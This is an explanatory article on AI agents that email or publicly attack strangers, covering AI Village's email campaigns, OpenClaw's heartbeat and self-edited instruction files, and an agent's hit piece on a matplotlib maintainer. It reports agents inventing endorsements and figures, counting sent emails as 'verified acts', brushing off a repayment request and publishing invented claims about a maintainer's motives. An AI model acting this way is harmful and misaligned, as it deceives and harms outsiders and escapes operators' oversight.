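# AI agents that email or publicly attack strangers, and who answers for it

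## How an AI agent comes to contact a stranger

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. It takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. In 2025 and 2026, some agents wrote to people who had no part in the projects running them, and a few published attacks on volunteers who had rejected the agents' work. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received a message from a sender named "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" thanking him for four decades of work in computing.

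Pike responded furiously in public. The programmer Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used public logs to trace the email to AI Village, an experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives a group of agents computers, a shared chat and a goal. That week's goal was to do random acts of kindness. No person chose Pike as a recipient or read the email before it was sent. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page on that week, the agents worked "almost entirely autonomously" after one opening message. Some people who saw the email blamed Anthropic, which trained the Claude model but had nothing to do with the experiment. The mistake is easy to make because a stranger sees only an account name and a message, and several organisations may be involved.

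### The parts of an agent

*It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, explains that an agent's output goes straight into another program and makes that program do something, whereas a chatbot's output is displayed for the user to read. The post's writer had received six emails from an agent within a minute. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent software, adds that an agent keeps a record from one session to the next and makes plans of several steps.

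An AI agent's underlying model only reads and writes text. Software called the agent framework finds any tool request in the model's text, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. The model keeps nothing between sessions, so files on disk serve as the agent's memory. Accounts give the agent a name and an address in the outside world. For example, each AI Village agent had a Google Workspace account because Sage wanted to see how agents cope with real tasks such as running a merchandise store.

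The best-known framework of 2026 is OpenClaw, free and open-source software that people run on their own machines. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It took its present name in late January 2026 and, according to Li and colleagues, gathered 60,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub within four days and more than 360,000 by late April. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that later matter to strangers: OpenClaw stores its data on the user's machine, with no central server in between, and it works with models from many companies, including models that run entirely on that machine.

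### How OpenClaw starts work unprompted

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs continuously in the background and can start a turn by itself. In each turn, the Gateway sends the model text, and the model responds with tool requests until it has finished.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory, describes how OpenClaw inserts a set of plain-text files from the agent's folder into the model's prompt on every turn. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, SOUL.md holds the agent's personality and limits, USER.md holds facts about the user, and HEARTBEAT.md holds a short checklist for periodic check-ins. OpenClaw inserts MEMORY.md, a file of long-term memories, only in private sessions.

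The check-in, or heartbeat, is the simplest way for an agent to act when nobody has asked it to. In OpenClaw's documentation of April 2026, the default interval was 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins. At each interval the Gateway sent the model a fixed prompt in place of a user's message. The prompt told the model to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly and ignore old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a set acknowledgement, which the Gateway discarded. Otherwise the model could use its tools as on any other turn. By default check-ins ran day and night, which allowed 48 turns a day at the 30-minute interval. If the checklist was empty, the check-in was cancelled, but if the file was missing, the turn went ahead and the model decided what to do. The Gateway by default sent the model's closing reply to no one, so the operator,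 meaning the person or organisation that sets up the agent and can switch it off, might hear nothing about the turn, though a transcript stayed on the machine.

By November 2026 OpenClaw had retired heartbeats as a separate feature. According to its guide, *Heartbeat migration*, a new set-up gets one ordinary scheduled job instead, called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes and reports to the owner by direct message.

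Scheduled jobs had existed alongside heartbeats from early on. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, from April 2026, gives "run this every morning" as a typical use. The Gateway saves each job to disk so that it survives a restart, and can run it in a session separate from the operator's main conversation. In the December 2026 version, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, an agent that has done the same task several times offers to schedule it and should ask the user to confirm first. That confirmation relies on guidance to the model, so the operator's tool permissions are a firmer control.

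An agent can also edit its own files, including its operating rules. It could write a list of next steps into HEARTBEAT.md, and at the next check-in the Gateway would feed the list back to it as instructions, without any human input in between.

The default files urge caution about strangers. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* included the lines "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)" and "When in doubt, ask before acting externally". By November, a single line had replaced them: "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for". These lines are part of a prompt, so they restrain the agent only as far as the model follows them. OpenClaw advises keeping operating rules in AGENTS.md and using SOUL.md for voice and style, so an operator who rewrites SOUL.md to change the agent's personality can lose the caution too. Both versions of the template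 also invite the agent to edit the file ("This file is yours to evolve") and ask it to tell the user of any change. The agent that attacked a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, in February 2026 ran under an altered SOUL.md.

In the laboratory, this machinery seldom produces an act that nobody asked for. Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to use heartbeats and scheduled jobs to pursue goals alone, but found that the agents nearly always came back to their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently. This may be partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run, but the pattern persisted after an upgrade on 10 February. The AI Village agents, which ran on different software, needed only the one opening message. So an email that looks unprompted may have had a great deal of human direction behind it or almost none, and its recipient cannot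 tell which from the text.

### Who stands behind an act

Four parties usually make an agent's act possible, and each has a different view of it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, which trained the language model | The text of each request, if the agent uses the developer's own online service; nothing if the model runs on the operator's machine | It can refuse requests or close the customer's account; it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded |
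| Framework authors | For OpenClaw, nothing of a running copy | They can change the defaults in the next release; installed copies keep working |
| Operator | The instruction files, logs and messages, for an operator who looks | Everything: the instructions, the accounts and the machine |
| Hosting platform, such as an email provider, code host or blog host | The account, its activity and its connection records, without the instructions behind them | It can remove posts and close accounts on its own service |

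In Pike's case, Anthropic developed the model, Sage operated the agent, and Google hosted the email account. Sage's logs recorded every step from goal to message, and Willison could trace those steps because Sage publishes its logs. When an operator publishes nothing, an outsider may have to match the model developer's record of the text with the hosting platform's record of the account, and neither company has an obvious reason to share its records with a stranger. Account names do not help much either. Weidener and colleagues report that security researchers found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

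An operator has wide power to stop an agent, but a partial measure can leave gaps. Willison pointed out that taking away an agent's email account may not be enough, because an agent with free use of a browser could register a new webmail address. In February 2026, however, the agent that Shapira and colleagues asked to open a ProtonMail account could not finish the registration without help. Switching off the machine works whether or not the agent can open a new account, provided that the operator is paying attention.

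Responsibility can be hard to assign when so many parties are involved. In one of the laboratory tests, an agent wiped its email set-up at the request of someone who was not its owner. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the framework's developers or the model's provider. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, find responsibility similarly divided across OpenClaw as a whole, where plug-in developers are also involved and the software's licence disclaims liability, although a stranger who receives an agent's email has never accepted that licence.

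### Principals, third parties and accountability

An agent's principal is anyone whose instructions it should follow, usually its operator or a user to whom the operator has given access. A third party is someone the agent affects who is not a principal and has no agreement with the operator. Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish owners from "non-owners", but they define a non-owner as anyone who interacts with an agent without administrative control over it. Their definition includes invited users but excludes people the agent writes about and never contacts.

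A customer who buys a ticket through an airline's chatbot has a contract with the airline, on terms both sides accepted. The customer can ask for a refund, complain to a named company or fly with another airline next time. Pike had no contract with Sage, had agreed to no terms of service and had paid nothing that could be refunded. Nobody asked him whether he wanted to take part. A notice at the foot of the email warned that the project publishes all conversations with the agent by default, so a reply from Pike could have ended up online as well.

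In September 2026, the security writer Schneier published an email he had received in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. According to the email, the sender was an autonomous Claude instance with $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10, and its rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity. That rule is a sensible guard against impersonation, but it can also leave the recipient with nobody to complain to.

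Whether anyone answers to such a recipient depends on how accountability is defined. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens's article on European government, defines it as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a professional body or a journalist. It need not be the actor's principal, which makes the definition useful for third parties. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For Bovens, though, some consequence has to be possible, or the actor is only giving out information. Public logs like AI Village's make an operator's conduct easier to examine but don't oblige the operator to defend it to anyone.

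Nguyen and colleagues apply this definition to OpenClaw and argue that some arrangements leave nobody able to take the actor's place, however hard people try. Nobody can sue or imprison software, and in the matplotlib case the agent was the only visible actor for more than a week while nobody could identify its operator. The conclusion seems too strong. Nguyen and colleagues limit it to arrangements that stay as they are, and a hidden operator is still a person or organisation that could be held accountable once found.

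It helps to ask separately who caused an act, who can be found, and who must pay or put it right. Finding the cause means looking at what the operator wrote, what the agent had added to its own files, and what the model did with both. Identifying the operator and the model behind the act, known as attribution, depends largely on records that companies hold. Who must pay or put it right depends on the law and on platforms' rules, which may make a party responsible for an act it never chose. Willison had worked out by the following day how the Christmas email came about and who ran the agent, but that did not settle whether Sage owed Pike anything for it.

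## Emails from the AI Village to charities, journalists and programmers

Sage's AI Village began on 1 April 2025 with four agents. Its agents emailed strangers in bulk that autumn, and one then wrote to Pike almost nine months into the project. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, a funding appeal covering the year from May 2025, listed a team of three people.

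In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith, who co-created the project and directs Sage, explains that each agent has its own computer, a Google Workspace account, a GitHub account and a place in the group chat. A server acts as the agent framework and sends the model a new screenshot after each click or stretch of typing. After every 40 actions, the server prompts the agent to write down what it needs to remember. The agent then starts a new session with those notes in place of the full history.

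The goals are open-ended, and the agents need other people for many of them. In the Village's first nine months, Sage set 16 goals, from raising money for charity to finding readers on the newsletter site Substack. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Sage's review of that period, Tekofsky mentions a park event that drew 23 people and an experiment for which the agents recruited 39 participants. Sage stepped in during the experiment because the agents were about to mislead participants about payment and ethics board approval. Otherwise it mostly left them alone. Viewers could post in the group chat until summer 2025, when Sage stopped this to see what the agents would do by themselves.

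### How a refusal became an endorsement

On 20 October 2025 Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person may qualify for, and all the Claude agents began promoting it to charities by email. From 3 November the goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents copied the New York Times game Connections and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about their version.

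In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published that November, Tekofsky counts about 300 emails that four Claude agents (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.1, and versions 3.7 and 4.5 of Sonnet) tried to send in two weeks. Most contained factual errors or made-up information. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Tekofsky followed one of the false claims from its beginning. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, was the only organisation to answer the emails about the benefits tool, and it refused twice, through one representative who wrote to Opus 4.1 and another who wrote to Sonnet 4.5. (A summary on AI Digest's timeline, which a Claude model wrote, puts the number of replies at zero. Several figures later in this story come from summaries of the same kind.)

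Opus 4.1 took Heifer's refusal at face value, but Sonnet 4.5 read some approval into it. Heifer's representative had written only that the charity could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning text, the notes a model produces before it acts, that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and treated this as a sign that the charity's staff had "read and reviewed our tool". It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this counted as "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already use or approve of a product.

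The agents exaggerated the claim more as they sent more emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, and at one point it credited the testing to Heifer's Senior Director. In fact, o3, an OpenAI model in the Village, had done the testing. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and made up one or two more charities that were supposedly joining. Sonnet 3.7 wrote that Heifer had "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs". Opus 4.1 began by mixing its own refusal with Sonnet 4.5's version of events, and after tens of emails it was calling the tool "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

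The memory system probably explains part of this. An agent's notes outlast the messages they summarise, so a phrase like "social proof" can appear in every later prompt after the refusal behind it has dropped out of the context. This doesn't explain Opus 4.1's case, because its notes held both the "social proof" claim and the refusal, and the server put both into every prompt. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink" and found no stated intention to deceive in the reasoning behind the Heifer emails.

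The puzzle-game emails are harder to blame on garbled notes, because no misleading claim was circulating in the group chat that time. Most of the agents stayed accurate for their first five to ten emails. The exception was Sonnet 4.5, which told the games channel Wanderbots at the outset that it had been following the channel "for years". Later, Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 invented teacher testimonials and usage figures. Its reasoning text for the figures was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That reads like a note on what a persuasive email should contain, which the model followed even though it had no real figures.

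For the 2025 review, Sage searched 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning and found only 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting fake web addresses. Searching summaries could miss cases that appear only in the full text.

Agents built on other companies' models sent far fewer emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven, all of them truthful by Tekofsky's reading. GPT-5 also wrote seven, but these, like the Claude emails, contained false claims about Heifer and made-up endorsements. The o3 agent wrote none. Seven emails are too few to show that Gemini is more truthful, since the Claude agents' puzzle-game emails were only beginning to go wrong at about that point. Sage also runs a single copy of each model with its own accumulated notes, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much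 from that copy's history. GPT-5's emails do show that the problem was not confined to Claude and could appear within a handful of emails.

These emails wronged both their recipients and Heifer. The recipients got false information. Heifer had read the request and turned it down, which is all that a stranger can be expected to do, and the agents then used its name to vouch for the tool. Tekofsky's post, which discusses the emails mainly as evidence on whether language models lie, mentions no correction sent to Heifer or the recipients. Sage did not tell the agents to stop writing to strangers until late December.

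### The email to Rob Pike

On 22 December Binksmith set the ten agents a holiday goal: together, they were to do as many kind acts as they could that week, the more "wonderful" the better, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. So a human decided that the agents should approach many members of the public. The agents chose email as their main method and picked the recipients.

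The agents also changed what they were counting. They devised a check called "Law M", which required them to click Send, see Gmail's "Message sent" notice and confirm that the Sent folder had grown by one. This showed that an email had been sent, but not whether anyone appreciated it. GPT-5.2 told the staff of The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, that there was no need to reply, although a reply was the obvious way to get the confirmation that Binksmith had asked for.

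AI Digest's page on the goal includes a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain mistakes. According to the narrative, Opus 4.5 sent 11 thank-you emails on the first day and Haiku 4.5 sent 24. On the second day, Haiku 4.5 sent another 31 and a Claude Sonnet agent wrote to 14 craft bloggers. The total of "verified acts" was 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. The only confirmed warm response by then was from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-caning business.

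In the autumn, most of the agents' emails never arrived because the agents had invented the addresses. By Christmas, Opus 4.5 had found a way to get real ones. Each change to a project's code on GitHub carries its author's name and email address, and adding ".patch" to the change's web address brings up the raw text, including addresses that people have hidden on their profile pages. Developers leave their addresses there to record who wrote each change, not to invite email.

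The logs that Willison extracted contain the agent's progress notes on the email to Pike.

| Time on 25 December (UTC) | State of the email |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | The agent has found Pike's address in a change to the Go code and typed it into the "To" field |
| 18:39:29 | It has added the subject line |
| 18:42:26 | It has typed six paragraphs of text but has not checked them on the screen |
| 18:43:34 | It has sent the email, and the Sent folder has gone from 58 messages to 59 |

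Just under six minutes passed between the first note and the last. The agent's session ended three times before the email was ready, and each time the agent left itself a note on what it still had to do. In the notes that Willison published, the agent wrote in detail about whether the subject and body had appeared properly in Gmail, but did not consider whether Pike would want the message.

Pike was the third person Opus 4.5 emailed that morning. It wrote to Anders Hejlsberg, who designed the programming language C#, at 10:14, to Guido van Rossum, who created Python, at 10:28, and to Pike at 10:43 (Pacific time, which the agents' mailbox used). Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson were next on its list of candidates. If AI Digest's narrative is right, Haiku 4.5 had already emailed Eich and Torvalds the day before, although Binksmith had advised the agents not to cluster on the same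 attempt.

The email disclosed that it came from an AI. It was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", with a link to the AI Village, and the notice at the foot began "You are interacting with an AI system". But the sender's name was a model's, the address ended in agentvillage.org, and the text did not mention Sage or anyone there Pike could write to. Willison thought the choice of name was bad design because it had led some readers to blame Anthropic. The emails from "GPT-5.2 Model" could have led readers to make the same mistake about OpenAI. Sage could have avoided this by putting its own name in the sender line.

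### Complaints, and Sage's reply

Pike complained publicly on the social network Bluesky. He was mostly furious at the AI industry for its spending and environmental damage, and saw the thank-you note as a final insult. Other recipients wrote back to the agents. Van Rossum replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, a programmer known for work on the web library React, asked the agent to tell the whole Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'", and to confirm that it had raised the subject for discussion.

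According to AI Digest's narrative, the agent discovered both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day. That time must be wrong for van Rossum's complaint, because the agent's log shows that it emailed him at 10:28 Pacific time (18:28 UTC). The agent also remarked that the complaints supported "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced on 26 December. So it probably read them on the 26th, by which time Sage had already decided to act.

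Binksmith replied to Willison's article on Twitter, writing that the agents had not emailed many people until recently and that Sage had not "really grappled with" the behaviour. Sage had now told the agents, both in their prompt and in a message, not to send unsolicited emails. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have done this in the autumn, when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty. Binksmith estimated that the wasted time would be "pretty minimal", but said that Pike and others had reacted more negatively than Sage had predicted. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes Binksmith's broader defence that watching how agents approach open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

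Both claims may be true. A thank-you note takes less than a minute to read, and the published logs do have research value. But the recipients were giving their attention to research they had not joined, and Pike's anger had little to do with lost time. Sage had already accepted a duty towards outsiders in September, when it stopped the agents from misleading people who had volunteered for their experiment. Until the complaints arrived, it gave no comparable protection to people who had not volunteered.

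At 18:00 UTC on 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents stopped their campaigns and began preparing contributions to open-source projects, which would have put a similar burden on maintainers, the people who decide which contributions to accept. At 18:37 Binksmith also ruled out pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments on GitHub. Later that day Atlas Goldberg, a member of the Village's community, suggested a website where people could ask for help. The agents built one within hours and asked Binksmith to approve it. They spent the afternoon watching their inbox but got no answer.

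### Does contacting a stranger need a human decision?

Willison had read Tekofsky's November post and thought it missed the point. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real fault was letting them send unsolicited email to people without human review. He said that taking up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision".

A comparison of the two batches supports this. The autumn emails were full of falsehoods, but the Christmas emails were the ones that made people angry, even though the one to Pike was a fairly careful summary of his career. A more accurate model would have spared the charities many false claims about Heifer, but it would not have helped Pike.

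A person did make a decision here, since Binksmith set a goal that called for kindness to many different people. People also send bulk email every day, and the fact that somebody chose to send it doesn't make it more welcome. To rule out what happened at Christmas, Willison's principle has to require a person to decide to send a particular message to a particular recipient.

Review at that level would require effort from the sender. Approving 157 thank-you notes one at a time is tedious, and a reviewer would soon start to wonder whether a chair-caning business or a retired programmer really needed one. Somebody at Sage would also have agreed to each email and could be asked why. Review would be less dependable as a check on facts. To catch the false claim that Heifer had "validated" the tool, a reviewer would have needed to know, or look up, that Heifer had refused it. Whether such emails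 are lawful is a separate question, and the answer may not depend on who sent them.

Sage's first remedy fell short of this because it told the agents not to send such emails but left them their accounts. Like the cautions in OpenClaw's default files, the instruction relied on the model's obedience, but Tekofsky's review of 2025 describes agents developing habits that overrode explicit instructions over time. OpenAI models, for example, kept abandoning their assigned tasks to work on spreadsheets. An instruction of this sort also covers only the channels its author thought of. On 26 December the agents obeyed the rule about email straight away, but within 37 minutes they were preparing to approach people through GitHub, which the rule didn't mention.

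Taking away the Gmail accounts would have stopped the agents from using Gmail, however they interpreted the rule. They would still have had their GitHub accounts and a browser, which Willison pointed out an agent might use to register a new address. Some agents had also used their Google log-ins to join Substack and Twitter, where they could send unwanted messages too. These gaps may have mattered less in 2025, because CAPTCHAs had blocked the agents' efforts to recruit participants that September. Agents have become much better at using computers since then, so an operator can't count on such obstacles for long.

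Removing the accounts would also have stopped the agents from answering people who wrote to them first and from organising the events that Sage wanted to study. Sage could instead hold every email to a new recipient until a person approves it. The mail system would enforce this, so it would not depend on the model's compliance, but it would cover only the accounts that Sage controls. A prompt can at least include instructions about the channels that a technical block misses, so it makes sense for an operator to use both.

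### Whether the rule held in 2026

The December ban did not last in its original form. On 23 March 2026 Sage asked the agents to contact AI agents outside the Village and let them choose how. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), another page with a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that within half an hour the agents had opened more than 20 "outreach issues" on the GitHub pages of outside agent projects. An issue is a public message to a project, usually a bug report or a request, which the people who run the project generally have to deal with. The true number is uncertain because some of the issues the agents said they had opened turned out not to exist.

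Some of the projects responded warmly. CogniRelay, which builds memory tools for agents, accepted Claude Opus 4.5 as a test subject. But the episode seems to conflict with the rule against GitHub comments. Either Sage had relaxed that rule for projects about AI agents or the agents had ignored it, and it's unclear from the narrative which happened. It is also hard to separate contacting an AI from contacting a person, since an outside agent usually has a human owner who reads its messages or pays for its replies.

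In early April, the agents were raising money for Doctors Without Borders. An account clearly labelled as a bot, "Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot)", posted updates on the campaign's donations in an open thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people.

Sage then gave the agents a tool for requesting approval of unsolicited outreach. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, which covers the rest of the fundraising campaign, records that Binksmith introduced it on the Village's 378th day, 14 April. A bug lost all of that day's requests, and Tekofsky fixed it the next day while urging the agents to be more creative than posting links. Approvals were slow. The campaign ended with $510 from 17 donors, compared with $1,984 in the Village's first fundraising drive, when human viewers could still help in the chat. The slow approvals and the loss of viewers' help may each have contributed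 to the lower total.

According to Binksmith's June 2026 account, an agent must use the tool before it contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people. The agent states the recipient and what it wants to send, and someone at Sage approves or denies the request. The test is whether the message would provide "substantial value to the human recipient". Sage adopted it after finding that agents often overestimated how much their messages were worth to people, or did not consider this. Agents still don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to contact other AIs.

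This is close to what Willison had asked for, because a person now decides on each recipient and each message. But it still relies partly on the agent following instructions. When Sage denies a request, the system prompts the agent not to go ahead, and Binksmith describes nothing that would block it from doing so. The reviewers' workload has also grown. According to the July version of the same guide in the AI Village newsletter, the agents run eight hours a day, about twice as long as in December. By late August, according to a post by AI Village on the forum LessWrong, there were 27 agents in the main Village and another 11 in a side Village open to the public.

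So in the summer of 2026 the rule still required agents to ask for approval first. It is harder to tell from Sage's description of its own system how faithfully they obeyed. But Sage, unlike most operators, has given outside researchers more than a year of transcripts, which they could use to check the approvals against what the agents sent.

A dispute in August involved a problem that approval of first contact doesn't address. Claude Opus 4.6 was trading on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money called mana, and had borrowed about 5,000 mana from another user. It put much of its balance on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, partly because it had wrongly recorded him as the winner of two Grand Slam titles. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction from the public logs by the pseudonymous observer floomf2653, reports that on 6 August, the day before the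 loan was due, the agent was considering selling its position at a loss to repay it, and that somebody then broke into its Manifold account and sent most of its mana away.

Other users began urging the agent to repay its lender, and one sent it 5,000 mana to do so. Another Village agent, GLM-5.2, whose task was to look after the agents' well-being, described the messages as a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Opus 4.6 changed a line in its notes to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it wrote that it would not repay the loan even if somebody gave it the full amount, because repaying it would contradict its goal.

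Floomf2653 thinks GLM-5.2's description was a large part of why the agent refused. The order of events fits that reading, although the agent also had an obvious motive, since its goal was to keep its balance up. The sums were play money and the lender had chosen to deal with the agent, so the lender's position differed from Pike's. Even so, the case is relevant to whether complaining to an agent works. In December the agents took Abramov's and van Rossum's objections seriously, but by then Binksmith had very probably already told them to stop. In August they had no such message, and they treated reasonable requests as harassment. Someone with a grievance against an agent would do better to write to its operator, if they can find out who that is.

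### A letter to a philosopher

In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The sender described itself as a Claude Sonnet model running as an autonomous agent with memory that lasted between sessions. It discussed one of Shevlin's recent papers and said it addressed "questions I actually face". Shevlin posted about the email online, and more agents then wrote in with follow-up questions.

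At first nobody could say who was behind the email. Landymore pointed out in *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* that a person might have told the agent to write it, or written it themselves. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks Claude writes this way because it has in effect been told to play an assistant that is humble, curious and unsure whether it is conscious, and that it could equally well play a very different character.

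The operator, Alexander Yue, came forward on X about a month after the email, according to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* (Stokel-Walker, 25 March 2026). Yue, a physics and computer science student at Stanford University, had written the agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it a memory, web access and limited credit, and told it to decide for itself what it wanted to do and "who it will become". The article describes the experiment as Yue's own, although its subtitle calls the system "Stanford-built".

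Yue says the agent noticed that its resources were limited, turned to philosophy papers and then emailed their authors. Besides Shevlin, it wrote to a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind. If Yue is right, this email involved less human direction than the one to Pike, since Yue had not asked the agent to contact anyone. But the account rests on Yue's word, whereas Willison had a published log to work from. Both Yue and Shevlin warned against treating the email as evidence that the agent was conscious.

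Shevlin was taken aback but interested, and wrote back. The agent never read his reply, perhaps because of an error, and the other two researchers did not respond. Shevlin's reaction was very different from Pike's, although both emails were polite, specific to the recipient's work and open about coming from an AI. An operator, let alone an agent, would have had trouble predicting which man would mind. Shevlin expects such emails to become normal and told Fast Company that he might have to rely on an agent to filter them.

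More emails from AI agents had arrived by September. *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, a Tom's Guide article that draws on a New York Times report, describes one sent to the AI researcher Cameron Berg by "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Claude Opus 5. The agent offered its own perspective for Berg's research on AI consciousness. Another agent wrote to Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, to ask for money to keep itself running. The article doesn't name an operator for either agent.

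## The post attacking a matplotlib maintainer

The agents that wrote to Pike, Shevlin and Ord were polite, but in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh after he turned down its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library that people download about 130 million times a month. He told the story in a series of blog posts, starting with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

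The agent used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog matched the account's profile photo to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. Crab and lobster references are common among OpenClaw users.

### The pull request and why Shambaugh closed it

Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib could join some arrays of numbers faster. Its code used np.column_stack, which interleaves the arrays' elements in memory. Another function, np.vstack, copies each array as one block, and the program can then swap the result's rows and columns without further copying. When the arrays have matching dimensions, both methods give the same result. Shambaugh timed the change, described it in GitHub issue 31130 and left it for somebody else to make. The issue was labeled "Good first issue".

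The agent took up the task around 10 February in pull request 31132 and described its work on its own site, in *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026). It first used a script to replace all 52 uses of np.column_stack across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost at once because the script had ignored cases where one array has a single dimension and the other has two. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, which passed. It noted that it should have tested the code on its own machine first.

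The agent later claimed a 36% speed-up, based on a fall from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The arithmetic is right, but the figure describes a reduction of about seven millionths of a second in one array operation. It doesn't show how much faster matplotlib would draw a chart, and Shambaugh had already found the gain. The agent's accounts of the change also differ. In a post dated the next day, it mentions only three safe locations in three files, perhaps because it had revised the code again.

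Mossdorf writes in *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, that Shambaugh closed the pull request on 11 February. Shambaugh pointed out in a comment that the contributor's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and said that the issue was "intended for human contributors".

Two rules lay behind this. Matplotlib requires contributors who use AI to "fully understand the proposed changes" and be able to explain them, and its policy makes it "strictly forbidden" to post AI-generated content through bots or agents. The maintainers require a human who understands each change because coding tools have produced more poor contributions than volunteers can review. Golin (2026) quoted the policy in full on 23 February, when proposing that NuttX, an open-source operating system, adopt it.

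The maintainers had been tightening this policy before the agent appeared. An early version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* told people to "be wary" of posting a model's output as comments. By November 2025 Matplotlib had changed this to "Do not post".

The other rule applied because the issue was one of the easy tasks the maintainers set aside so that new programmers can learn how to contribute. The agent had been looking for such tasks and planned to find more "to build experience with open-source workflows".

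### What the agent wrote about Shambaugh

The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It then tagged Shambaugh in a comment on the closed pull request, where it linked to the post and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The link in its first comment was wrong, so it deleted that comment and posted another.

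The agent had researched Shambaugh before writing. It later published the commands it had used, under the note "Research the target". They fetched his GitHub profile and listed everything he had submitted to matplotlib. The search turned up at least seven accepted changes that made the library faster, one of them by 25%. The agent based its charge of hypocrisy on the fact that matplotlib had accepted Shambaugh's 25% speedup but refused the agent's 36% one.

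The comparison fails because the two percentages measure different pieces of code. It is also not hypocritical for an experienced maintainer to submit improvements while keeping a beginner's task for beginners. Shambaugh had found the 36% improvement himself and offered it to others, a fact missing from the charge. If he had wanted to protect his record of speed-ups, he would presumably have made the change and taken the credit.

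The agent then claimed to know what Shambaugh had been thinking. It wrote that the pull request had "threatened him" and put a thought in his head: "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" It said that he had "lashed out" to protect "his little fiefdom", and concluded, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." The agent could not have learned any of this from a list of code changes. Shambaugh says that it also presented other hallucinated details as truth, though he doesn't list them. The agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was "better than this".

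Some of the post was accurate, which probably made it more persuasive. Shambaugh had closed the pull request because an agent wrote it, he had not reviewed the code first, and he had a record of similar improvements. A reader who checked those facts on GitHub would have found them correct, and might then have believed the rest.

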